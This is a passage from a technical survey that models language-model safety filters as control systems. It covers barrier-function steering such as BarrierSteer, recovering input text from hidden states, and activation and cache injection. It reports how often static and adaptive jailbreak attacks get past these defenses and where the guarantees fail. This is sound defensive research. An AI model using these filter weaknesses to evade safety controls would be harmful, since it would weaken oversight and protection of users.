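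Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, applies the argument to each layer separately and is more cautious about real training. Computers store weights with finite precision, so the possible weights form a grid, and every set of grid points has measure zero. Clipping the gradients or weights also breaks the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore describes an idealized model, and experiments are needed to determine whether real models have collisions.

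### Searching for collisions and recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 texts from four datasets and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2-small and a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, and again they found no collisions.

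The SipIt algorithm recovers a text from its vectors at one layer. Because of the attention mask, the vector at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, so SipIt can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then keeps that token and searches for the second in the same way. For a 20-token text in GPT-2-small, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about $10^{94}$ such texts. SipIt uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

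SipIt recovered all 100 such texts exactly, averaging 28 seconds each, but took more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It tolerates errors in the vectors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) independently tested SipIt on 100 ten-token texts and also recovered all of them. Their own method searches among continuous vectors and picks a token only at the end. Its failures were mostly on common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together.

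SipIt needs the vectors at all positions, so these results apply to a whole row of the grid, not a single cell. They supply the step missing from Qasim and colleagues' argument about the vectors at a single layer. For unedited text, one layer's vectors at all positions are a state, because SipIt can recover the text from them.

For a single vector, Nikolaou and colleagues have a proof that recovery is possible but no efficient algorithm.

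### Why a barrier method needs more than injectivity

If each text has its own vector, there is a function $F$ with

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, w),$$

where $w$ is the next token. One could evaluate $F$ by looking up the text that belongs to $h_t$, appending $w$ and running the model. In this sense, the hidden state of an unedited model is a state after all.

Any label that is different for every text also determines what the model does next. For example, suppose someone lists all possible texts in alphabetical order and numbers them. A text's number then determines how the model continues it, but the number would be a poor basis for a safety filter, because the model may continue texts with neighboring numbers very differently.

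Barrier methods rely on nearby states having nearby successors. A filter measures the state with some error, or replaces $F$ with a learned approximation, and if $F$ is steep, a small error in the current vector becomes a large one in the next. In the toy model with a = 1.01, appending "a" gives:

| Text | $h$ now | $h$ after appending "a" |
|---|---|---|
| a b c | 0.0033 | 1.265 |
| c | 0 | 1.515 |

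The gap grows 75-fold, from 0.0033 to 0.25. If values of $h$ up to 1.4 are safe, a filter has to distinguish 0.0033 from 0 to know whether "a" is a safe continuation. With a = 1.0001, the gap would grow 7,500-fold. So changing the numbers slightly removes the exact collision, as the theorem predicts, but barely helps the filter. The sum and count don't have this problem, because they differ by 0.01 and 2 both before and after the new token.

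### Near-collisions in real models

With finite precision, exact collisions must exist as well. If GPT-2-small stores each of the 768 numbers in a vector in 16 bits, there are $2^{12288}$ possible vectors but about $2^{15992}$ texts that fill its context window. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the same calculation shows that collisions must exist among texts of about 3,900 tokens. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so collisions between realistic texts may still be extremely rare.

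Von Strauss looked for pairs of texts that produce the same vector in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 texts. He found none at the models' normal 16-bit precision or when he rounded the vectors to 8 bits per number. When he rounded them to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights, not the vectors.

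Von Strauss also divided the distance between two vectors by the number of tokens in which their texts differ. For the pairs with the lowest ratios, this distance per token tended to shrink as the texts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, so a single changed token tends to change the vector less in a longer text.

Some kinds of text produce near-collisions systematically. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating the last token of a long text changes the final vector less and less as the text grows, if position information fades with distance. At low precision, the vectors with and without the repeated token eventually become identical. Google's Gemini 1.5 showed a related weakness when asked for the last digit of a string of 1s that ended in 0. It began to answer 1 once the string had about 300 digits.

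*TIDE* (2026) reports near-collisions between short texts. The experiment compared the vectors of easily confused tokens, such as "their" and "there" or different numbers, when placed in the same sentences in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-type model. The distances were close to zero in most layers, and for numbers they remained small even in the last layer.

A near-collision is harmless if the two futures are also nearly the same. In the toy model, 100 c's and 101 c's have the same $h$, but appending "a" to each produces values that differ by only about 0.0001. The steepness of $F$ depends on the distance between the successors relative to the distance between the current vectors, so the distances between current vectors alone show only where $F$ could be steep.

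Rounding errors roughly indicate how precisely a filter can determine the vector. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the vectors that TinyLlama-1.1B computes for the same text in two 16-bit number formats. The distance between them, averaged over 50 math problems, was 0.002 at the first layer and 0.93 at the last. The last-layer distance is larger than the 0.62 between the closest pair of different texts at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is rough because the two models may use different scales, but it suggests that changing the number format can move a vector about as far as switching between two similar texts.

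### Training the vector to be a state

Ordinary training doesn't require the last-layer vector to hold all the information needed to predict later tokens. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a model can predict every next token perfectly even if the vector it predicts from is not what the paper calls a belief state, a summary of the past that suffices for predicting the whole future. Suppose a name comes early in a sentence, the next token is certain to be a comma, and the token after that depends on the name. At the position before the comma, the vector only has to encode "comma", because attention can retrieve the name from the cache one step later.

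In some tasks, the newest token's vector still contains most of the information needed for the next prediction. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives language models sequences whose symbols depend on a hidden variable, so predicting well requires estimating that variable from the symbols so far. Replacing the newest token's vector at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B with the vector from another sequence usually changed the model's prediction to the one it made for the other sequence. In some settings, the vectors at the preceding four to six positions also had to be replaced. The experiment tests only the prediction of the next symbol, so the replaced vectors could still lack information needed for later predictions.

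In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add the missing requirement to training, which is that the last-layer vector $h_t$ and the next token must be enough to predict $h_{t+1}$. Their method, NextLat, trains a small second network to make this prediction and trains the transformer to produce vectors that make it possible. They prove that if both the next-token and next-vector predictions are perfect, $h_t$ is a belief state. The proof is recursive, since $h_t$ gives the probabilities of the next token, and $h_t$ and that token together give $h_{t+1}$. These two steps can be repeated to the end of the text without looking at the past again.

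One test of NextLat used taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true state is the current intersection and the destination. Two routes that share both should get the same continuation, and they did in 71% of cases with NextLat and 65% with ordinary training. When random detours interrupted the route, the NextLat model completed 95% of its trips legally, compared with 85% for the ordinarily trained model.

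For ordinary text, Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and let the small network draft several tokens ahead from a single vector, without access to the cache. The full model then checked the draft and accepted an average of 2.7 to 4.9 tokens beyond the first, depending on the type of text and the training. This is a rough measure of how many tokens ahead one vector is enough to predict. It probably understates how much information the vector contains, because some rejections must be due to the small network's own errors.

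NextLat does not change the transformer's architecture, so the model still uses its full cache to generate text. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts this method and discards the small network after training. The designer of a filter would have good reason to keep the network because it is an explicit, smooth approximation of $F$.

### What edits do to the hidden state

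The injectivity theorem covers vectors that a model computes from text without interference, not those created when a safety filter edits activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that an edited vector almost surely matches no text. Texts correspond to a finite set of points in a continuous space, and adding a typical steering vector to one of these points does not produce exactly another. In their experiments, SipIt found no matching text for edited vectors from open models.

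The lookup that defines $F$ therefore has no entry for an edited vector. Mishra and colleagues also prove that if someone edits the vector to equal that of a different text, the vectors at the next token almost surely differ, so two histories can share an edited vector and still have different futures.

In their theorem, one run is still edited at the next token and the other is never edited, so the runs' future inputs differ slightly. The toy model shows that $h$ can diverge even when the future inputs are identical. After "a", $h$ is 2, and an edit of −2 makes it 0, the same as after "c". If "a" comes next in both cases, with no further edits, $h$ becomes 2 in the first and 1.5 in the second, because the next value comes from the cache, which the edit did not change.

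The argument that the hidden state in principle determines what the model does next fails exactly when a filter starts to take effect, even without rounding errors or unusual texts.

### The same text with a different cache

The token string passes every test as long as nobody edits the model, because the cache is a function of the string. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) contains a direct test of what happens when someone does. It studies whether a model can detect changes to its own activations, holding the text fixed and varying only the cache.

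Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They fed it a fixed user message and a fixed reply, and in one of two conditions they added a steering vector for a concept, such as "death" or "bread", at layers 21 to 42. They then removed the steering vector but kept the resulting keys and values. Next, they added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, started the model's answer with "The answer is", and measured the probability of "yes".

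No token came from the steered model, so the string was identical with and without the injection. The results are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each steering vector:

| Background information in the prompt | P("yes") without injection | P("yes") with injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| An explanation of how a model could detect injections | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The cache also carried information about which concept had been injected. In another test, the model had to choose the concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read its preferences at layer 62 and found up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. Some concepts were easy to identify, with "programming" at 99.9% and "death" at 89%, but "cats" and "bread" were never identified correctly. Two larger models also responded to injections, although the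 helpful explanation made one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, less accurate.

Whether this counts as introspection is controversial. The injections hardly changed the responses to questions with obvious answers, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. However, the injections also shifted the answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. That makes the results harder to interpret as self-knowledge, but it is further evidence against the string as a state, because a change in the probabilities on any question counts against it.

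Editing activations at a layer below the last changes the keys and values of the layers above, so the string no longer determines what the model does next. An edit to the last layer's output, as in RE-Control, never enters the cache, so the string still suffices.

The string also determines what the model does next when a fixed, deterministic filter computes the cache edits from the text, as the Cache Processor does. The string is not enough if the filter samples its edits at random, as BRT-Align does, or if an operator switches the filter on halfway through. It is also not enough in an analysis of what edits could achieve, because the edits are then free inputs and two different sequences of them can accompany the same text. In these cases the state must include either the cache or a record of all past edits.

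### Entries that outlive evicted tokens

Even without edits, the string can fail to determine what the model does next if the software deletes part of the cache to save memory. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which gives each token an importance score and keeps only the entries with the highest scores. According to *MomentKV* (2026), the other entries are permanently deleted, and the attention weights are rescaled to sum to one over those that remain.

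The remaining entries still contain information from the deleted ones. Above the first layer, a token's key and value are computed from a vector to which attention has already added information from earlier tokens, and the software does not recompute the key and value when those tokens are deleted.

Adding a second layer to the toy model makes this visible. The second layer caches the values of $h$ from the first. Suppose the software deletes the first token's entries at both layers, so that only "c" is left:

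| Original text | Remaining text | Second-layer entry for "c" |
|---|---|---|
| a c | c | 0.5 |
| b c | c | −0.5 |
| c | c | 0 |

The same remaining string corresponds to three different caches, and later tokens will attend to different values depending on the cache. A sliding context window has the same problem, so the Markov chain on the last $T$ tokens is exact only for a model that recomputes its cache whenever the window moves.

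When a model evicts cache entries, the complete original text does not determine what it does next unless one also replays the deletions. Qasim and colleagues compared five eviction methods with the full cache and found that only 5% to 28% of the generated tokens matched. The cache actually in memory still works as the state, but if the eviction rule uses scores accumulated over time, the state must include those scores too, because they determine which entries the rule deletes next.

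| Candidate | Sufficient? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream across layers | Within one forward pass | Earlier tokens' keys and values stay fixed, and all edits are at the last position |
| Hidden state across tokens | In principle, for unedited text | Exact arithmetic and typical weights; fails once a filter can edit activations |
| KV cache | Yes | Needs the newest token or its last-layer vector to predict the next token, plus any scores that an eviction rule uses |
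| Token string | For an unedited model | The cache is the one that the model would compute from the string; edits must leave the cache alone or follow from the text by a fixed rule |

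## What forward invariance guarantees under each choice

A guarantee that a transformer's state never leaves the safe set lasts until the last layer if time is depth, and until the last token if time is position in the text. It covers only disturbances included in the mathematical model. For a language model, the important disturbances are random token sampling and text from outside.

### Invariance within one forward pass

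Singh and colleagues prove a barrier guarantee that treats depth as time. Their margin $b$ is a toxicity threshold minus the score that a classifier gives the last token's vector. The filter edits the first token, and attention carries the effect to the last one, so an edit affects $b$ by first changing its rate of change. The filter therefore has to monitor both $b$ and its rate of change, and if a run starts close to the boundary, $b$ must already be rising.

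An ordinary barrier filter lets the system come arbitrarily close to the boundary. To keep a minimum distance $\varepsilon$, Singh and colleagues use a function that becomes infinite at that distance, such as

$$V = \ln\frac{b}{b-\varepsilon}.$$

$V$ rises as $b$ approaches $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $V$ is 0.4 at $b = 0.3$, 2.4 at $b = 0.11$ and 4.6 at $b = 0.101$. The filter keeps $V$ below a fixed level, so $b$ can't fall to $\varepsilon$. The guarantee allows edits of any size, but it holds only in a region where editing the first token still affects the score.

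Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the smallest margin in each run had a median of 0.34 with their filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier filter, but their filter's typical edits were more than 50 times as large. In two runs with their filter, the margin still fell below $\varepsilon$. They consider it plausible that this happened because the simulated filter adjusted its edit at intervals, whereas the proof assumes continuous adjustment.

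Real layers are also separate steps. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, a residual network with enough layers can approximate a differential equation as closely as desired. But a trained model has a fixed number of layers. A point moving around the edge of a disc never leaves the disc, but if 12 straight steps, each along the current tangent, replace one radian of this motion, the point ends up outside the disc by 4% of its radius. With 100 steps, it is still 0.5% outside.

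Each layer also has its own weights and typical vector size, so a single safe set for all layers rarely makes sense. The designer needs a set for each layer, chosen so that for every vector in one layer's set, some allowed edit puts the next layer's vector in the next set. LiSeCo has a separate boundary at each layer but doesn't check that this condition holds from one layer to the next.

One can construct such a sequence by working backward. Suppose the state is a number $z$, each of three layers doubles it, each edit can be at most 1 in size, and $z$ must end up between −4 and 4:

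| Position | Largest acceptable size of $z$ |
|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 1.375 |
| Before layer 2 | 1.75 |
| Before layer 3 | 2.5 |
| After layer 3 | 4 |

Using the final limit of 4 at every layer would be too lax, since a value of 3 before layer 3 becomes at least 5. A single set that the edits can maintain indefinitely would be too strict, because it could extend only from −1 to 1, and a filter that runs for only a few layers can accept some values outside that range.

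Only the last set matters for the token the pass produces, since the logits come from the last vector. The earlier sets matter as steps toward the last one, and because the keys and values computed from their vectors stay in the cache.

The guarantee ends when the sampler draws a token, as A-LQR's error bound does, and for the same reasons. The new token's embedding may lie outside the first set, and all the sets change along with the layer functions. To extend the guarantee, a designer would have to show that the embedding of every token the sampler can draw lies inside the new first set, or that the filter can bring it there.

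Singh and colleagues allow only limited disturbances that enter through the edit to the first token, which excludes newly sampled tokens. In simulations with the worst-case disturbance of size 0.1, the margin turned negative in 18% of runs with their filter and 55% with the ordinary filter.

### How BarrierSteer learns its barriers

Tran and colleagues designed BarrierSteer to keep the hidden state in a safe set from token to token. It reads and edits $h_t$, the newest token's vector at layer 20.

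For the training data, they collected each model's responses to 320 harmful requests under nine kinds of attack. A classifier labeled each complete response as safe or unsafe, and every token's vector received the label of its response. This gave about 2.75 million vectors per model. They trained four small neural networks $b_1, \dots, b_4$ with the loss

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{\text{safe } h}\sum_k [-b_k(h)]_+ \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unsafe } h}\big[\min_k b_k(h) + \varepsilon\big]_+,$$

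where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The first term pushes all four functions to at least zero on safe vectors. The second pushes at least one of them to $-\varepsilon$ or below on each unsafe vector.

The labels carry some information about later tokens, since the harmless opening of a harmful response is labeled unsafe. But the loss is computed on each vector separately and has no term for how $b_k$ changes from one token to the next. Without a condition on that change, training produces a classifier that may happen to be a control barrier function but is not guaranteed to be one.

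Ravula and Ramesh make the same point about collision classifiers for robot arms, which do nothing to stop a safe position from leading to a collision at the next step. They add a third term to their loss,

$$\big[(1-\gamma)\,b(z_k) - b(z_{k+1})\big]_+,$$

which penalizes recorded steps that use up too much of the margin. With a fixed obstacle, their planner succeeded in 75.6% of trials, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings. Some of the gain may come from other changes, such as correcting each step instead of adding a penalty to the planner's objective. With random obstacles, success fell to 33.0%. Ravula and Ramesh attribute this to training on the steps of an uncorrected planner, which visits different states from the corrected one. Even a loss with the right condition may therefore fail to produce a valid barrier function for the filtered system.

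### One BarrierSteer edit

BarrierSteer models the hidden state with the equation

$$\dot h = u,$$

which means that the input alone determines how the vector changes. The nominal input is the move that the language model has just made, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. If any $b_k(h_t)$ is negative, BarrierSteer looks for the closest input that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - (h_t - h_{t-1})\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b_k(h_t)^\top u + \alpha\, b_k(h_t) \ge 0 \text{ for all } k.$$

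It then replaces $h_t$ with $h'_t = h_{t-1} + u^*$. This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. To avoid solving it at every token, the default version merges the barriers into one,

$$B(h) = -\frac1\kappa \ln \sum_k e^{-\kappa b_k(h)},$$

which is never larger than the smallest $b_k$ and comes close to it when $\kappa$ is large. A formula then gives $u^*$ directly. An edit takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP's search.

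By Theorem 1, $u^*$ satisfies $\nabla B(h)^\top u^* + \alpha B(h) \ge 0$, so a vector with $B \ge 0$ remains in the safe set "locally" and a violation shrinks by a factor of at least $e^{-\alpha}$. The theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth, which is true by design. It also assumes that over one step, nearby hidden states change in similar ways and the finite difference $h_t - h_{t-1}$ approximates the change well. Tran and colleagues use this approximation to choose a direction for the edit, not to predict a whole text.

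For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number with $b(h) = 1 - h$, so that values up to 1 are safe. Let $\alpha = 0.01$, the previous value be 0.5 and the proposed one 1.2. Then $b(1.2) = -0.2$ and its slope is −1, so the condition becomes

$$-u - 0.002 \ge 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u \le -0.002.$$

The nominal input is 0.7, and the closest allowed input is −0.002. The new value is therefore $0.5 - 0.002 = 0.498$, so the edit almost restores the previous value.

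Theorem 1 describes a much smaller correction, in which the violation shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.198. This is what happens if the step starts from 1.2. But the algorithm evaluates the barrier at $h_t$ and starts the step from $h_{t-1}$. Starting there helps when the previous value was safe. If the previous value was 1.1, the edit gives 1.098, which is still unsafe.

In many dimensions, the edit cancels the part of the latest move that lowers $b$ and leaves the rest. This cancellation seems to provide most of the protection against attacks. At $\alpha = 0.001$, where the $\alpha$ term contributes almost nothing, standard attacks succeeded about 3% of the time or less on three of the four models.

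BarrierSteer also makes no edit while every $b_k$ is at least zero, however quickly the margin is shrinking. A standard barrier filter would start to slow the decrease before the vector reached the boundary. For vectors inside the safe set, the theorem therefore describes an update the algorithm does not make.

### What the local model leaves out

The transformer computes the next layer 20 vector from the new token and the cached keys and values of layers 1 to 20. An edit to the layer 20 output comes too late to change those keys and values, so it can affect the next layer 20 vector only by changing which token the sampler draws. In the example, the value after 0.498 could be 0.6 or 1.4, and the equation $\dot h = u$ does not determine which.

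BarrierSteer checks the vector again at every token, so it can correct a value of 1.4 when it occurs. If edits have no size limit, software can put the vector back into any nonempty set at every token. This makes it easy to guarantee that the edited vector never leaves the set, but that guarantee implies little about the text. Making the same guarantee for a drone requires predicting where it will go, because a drone can't jump to a new position.

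A guarantee with predictive content would require a bound on the error in the predicted next vector. Wu and colleagues did this for their drone, using an encoder that compresses its 16-number state to 8 numbers and a linear equation that predicts the next 8. The largest prediction error they measured was 2.46. Allowing for that error made the margins negative for all three barriers, so the formal guarantee did not apply to the drone, although its flights improved. Tran and colleagues do not report an equivalent error for $\dot h = u$.

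BRT-Align has a more explicit horizon, the end of the response, and its greedy decoding adds no random disturbance. The same vector may be safe with five tokens left but unsafe with 50, because the response has more time to become unsafe. A finite-horizon safe set should therefore depend on the number of tokens left, but Karnik and Bansal's learned value function takes only the vector as input.

### BarrierSteer under attack

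Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful requests that they had excluded from training. The static attacks use prompts prepared without regard to the defense. The adaptive attack searches for prompts that succeed while the defense is running. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Static: no defense | SaP | BarrierSteer, α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | Adaptive: no defense | SaP | BarrierSteer, α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
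|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 73 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 61 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 19 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 62 | 63 | 25 | 13 |

The paper gives $\alpha = 0.01$ for its main results, but for every model except Qwen, those results match those it lists elsewhere for $\alpha = 0.1$. The difference between the two values matters most for the adaptive attack. At 0.01, BarrierSteer gives Gemma no protection against this attack and Ministral only a little.

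Strengthening the edit by raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 29% to 60%, while Llama's stayed at about 43%.

BarrierSteer's success depends on its edits as well as on detecting danger. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma only to trigger two fixed edits, 18% and 12.5% of attacks still succeeded, compared with none under BarrierSteer's own edits.

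They also trained 14 barriers on separate kinds of harm and merged them for Qwen2-1.5B. The share of harmful responses fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14. Forward invariance can't easily explain this drop. They set $\kappa$ to 0.01, so $B(h)$ can be at least zero only if the 14 barriers average at least $\ln(14)/0.01 \approx 264$. The training loss gives no reason to expect such values, since it is already zero when safe vectors score zero. The invariant set in Theorem 1 may therefore be empty. A very negative $B$ makes every edit stronger, which could explain the result, but the experiment measured only harmful responses, not the effect on useful ones.

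Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer provides no worst-case guarantee. They add that an edited vector may still be outside the safe set, and that the later layers and the sampler can produce unsafe text from a vector that the barriers accept.

### Why an unsafe cache can stay unsafe

With the KV cache as the state, the pass for each token starts from what all the earlier passes have stored, so Pakniyat calls the cache a "perpetually renewing initial condition". An invariance guarantee can therefore extend over the whole text, or at least until the context window is full.

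Because an ordinary model only appends to its cache, some safe sets are of limited use. Suppose a designer calls a cache safe if every token's entry is safe. The margin of the cache is then the smallest margin of any entry:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of the new entry | 4 | 2.5 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Margin of the cache | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 | −1 |

The system can stay in the safe set, but once the fourth entry has made the cache unsafe, no later token can make it safe again. A guarantee that violations will shrink over time therefore can't hold. Even without a violation, a borderline token at the start of a long conversation permanently reduces the margin.

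In some cases this is what the designer wants. If the cache contains a password that the model must not reveal, attention can retrieve it for as long as the entry exists. In other cases, such as an insult followed by an apology, the designer may want the system to be able to recover. The safe set can then be defined by what the model is likely to write next, which the cache and the newest token determine. The cache can leave such a set and return to it as later tokens change the probabilities.

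Another option is to rewrite old cache entries, as the Cache Processor of Oomerjee and colleagues does. A safety filter that did this could repair the cache after a violation, but it could not retract text that a user has already read.

### Safe sets of texts

When the state is the token string, the safe set is a set of prefixes, meaning texts the model may have written so far. The set is controlled invariant if every prefix in it has at least one allowed next token that leads to another prefix in the set.

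Suppose a program may be at most ten tokens long and must close every bracket it opens. A prefix of six opening brackets hasn't broken either rule yet, but the four remaining tokens can't close all six. The controlled invariant set contains only the prefixes with no more open brackets than remaining tokens. From any of these, the model can stay in the set by closing a bracket, or by writing a non-bracket token if none is open.

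The three-token model from the previous section shows why the filter needs a state to make such decisions. Its tokens a, b and c count as 1, −1 and 0, and $h$ is the newest token's number plus the mean of all numbers so far. Let the safe set be $h \le 1.3$, and take "a b c" and "c" as two prompts:

| Prompt | $h$ | Sum and count | $h$ after appending "a" | Is "a" allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 0 | 0, 3 | 1.25 | Yes |
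| c | 0 | 0, 1 | 1.5 | No |

A filter that reads only $h = 0$ can't decide whether to allow "a". If it always allows it, the second text leaves the safe set. If it never does, it blocks a safe continuation of the first. A filter that reads the sum $S$ and the count $n$ can calculate the answer. It allows "a" exactly when

$$1 + \frac{S+1}{n+1} \le 1.3.$$

The token b is always safe because its own number is −1 and the mean is at most 1, so $h$ can't exceed zero. The set is therefore controlled invariant, and a filter that reads $S$ and $n$ can keep $h$ at or below 1.3 for a text of any length. The filter that always blocks "a" at $h = 0$ also keeps these two texts safe, but it blocks more than necessary.

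Filters of this kind already exist for real models. One is CBF-LLM, which derives its barrier from a text classifier and constrains the next-token probabilities. Both Tran and colleagues and Karnik and Bansal cite it as earlier work.

If the filter can veto any token, the guarantee that the text stays in a given set of prefixes does not depend on the network's internals. It holds even if someone edits the activations or the cache. After such an edit, the string is no longer enough to predict what the model will write, but each new string is still the old one plus a token that the filter has accepted. The guarantee is therefore as good as the definition of the set, which for harmful language usually depends on a classifier that can misjudge text.

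Text that the filter does not choose, such as a user's message or a tool's output, is a disturbance. To keep the prefix in the safe set, the filter must either inspect this text before it enters the context or allow a tool call only if every possible result is acceptable.

### Sampling and small risks

An activation edit can make a token very unlikely but can't rule it out, because the softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. If any token leads out of the safe set, edits alone can't guarantee that sampled text stays inside it.

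Small risks add up over a long text. If a text has a 0.1% chance of leaving the set at each token, given that it has stayed in so far, the probability that it stays in the set for 1,000 tokens is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

| Chance of leaving per token | Still safe after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

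The filter can avoid this by removing the dangerous tokens before the sampler draws one. In the three-token model, it sets the probability of "a" to zero whenever "a" would push $h$ above 1.3, and rescales the other two probabilities. Then $h$ stays at or below 1.3 whichever token the sampler draws.

The same approach works for a safe set based on risk. For a text with a fixed maximum length, let $q$ be the probability that the unfiltered model will have written something harmful by the end. The cache and its newest token determine $q$, and so does the string if nobody edits the model. The set of texts with $q$ of at most 1% is not invariant under ordinary sampling, because one sampled token can raise $q$ to 50%. But the current $q$ is the average of its possible values after the next token, so if it is at most 1%, at least one token must keep it there. A filter can therefore remove every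 token that would raise $q$ above 1% and always have one left. When the text ends, $q$ is either 0 or 1, so a text whose $q$ stayed at or below 1% contains nothing harmful. Nobody can compute $q$ exactly for a real model, and a filter that uses a learned estimate cannot guarantee this.

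## What can be controlled under each choice

Controllability depends as much on the input as on the state. If software can add any vector to the hidden state, it can move that state anywhere in one step, so BarrierSteer's model $\dot h = u$ is trivially controllable. The same hidden state may be hard to reach when the only inputs are tokens.

Both cases occur in the three-token model, where a, b and c count as 1, −1 and 0, and $h$ is the newest token's number plus the mean of all numbers so far. After "a b c", $h$ is 0, and a direct edit can set $h$ to 1.9 at once. If we can only append tokens, we raise $h$ fastest by appending a's. After $m$ of them, $h$ is $1 + m/(m+3)$, so reaching 1.9 takes 27 tokens. If the text already has 300 tokens that sum to zero, reaching 1.9 takes 2,700 more tokens.

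Full control of the vector doesn't give full control of the text either. Suppose the model scores tokens a, b and c as $h$, $-h$ and 0 and applies the softmax. Token a is most likely when $h$ is positive, b is most likely when $h$ is negative, and all three are equally likely when $h = 0$. No edit to $h$ can raise the probability of c above one third.

GPT-2-small has a similar limit. It normalizes the last vector before computing the logits, and Pakniyat shows that this removes the vector's mean and length, so doubling the vector has almost no effect. The vector's 768 numbers keep only 766 degrees of freedom, whereas a probability distribution over 50,257 tokens has 50,256. Even unlimited edits to the vector can therefore produce only a small part of the possible distributions.

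Some inputs are weak because they act on something other than the stored state. Farid tried to free GPT-2 from repetition loops with three controllers: one raised the temperature when a loop began, one deleted the text back to the start of the loop, and one adjusted the temperature by feedback. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the controllers acting on the sampler while the context stores the loop. That explanation fits the two temperature controllers better than the one that deletes text from the context.

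### Choosing tokens

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) gave an early formal treatment of token inputs in *Taming AI Bots*. Their state is the window of the last $C$ tokens, which the user and the chatbot take turns adding to. They study what the user can make the chatbot say.

A model has some chance of writing any sentence, so Soatto and colleagues call it controllable only if some input makes the desired sentence almost certain within a limited number of steps. They consider only meaningful sentences, which they define as those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent.

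The last few tokens are provably controllable if, with the rest of the context fixed, one particular token determines the model's next token one-to-one. For GPT-2-small, each of the 50,257 choices for that token would have to produce a different next token. Real models are far from meeting this condition, since most one-word changes to a long text leave the most likely next word the same.

To get around this, Soatto and colleagues move from tokens to meanings and postulate that the map from one meaning to the next is effectively one-to-one. Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable depends on this postulate, which they call the "most fragile element" of their analysis and consider currently untestable. They also describe the defense as a game in which an adversary looks for the fastest route to toxic text and the chatbot adds its own inputs to delay it. They don't expect a tractable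 solution without simplifying assumptions.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) also uses the token string as the state. It allows gibberish, which makes its results more relevant to attacks. It assumes greedy decoding and excludes the trivial solution in which the user writes the desired output.

Their theorem concerns a single attention layer. The layer's output at a given position is a weighted average of values, some from the prompt and some from the text that the user can't change. To reach a target output, the prompt's share has to cancel whatever part of the text's share points away from the target. A prompt of $k$ tokens can't do this if

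$$\|y_\perp\| > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g}\,\sigma_v M_u .$$

Here $y_\perp$ is the part of the layer's output perpendicular to the target when the input is the fixed text alone. The number $g$ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the fixed tokens, $e^\alpha$ is the most that one prompt token can add to this sum, and $\sigma_v M_u$ is the maximum length of a prompt token's value vector.

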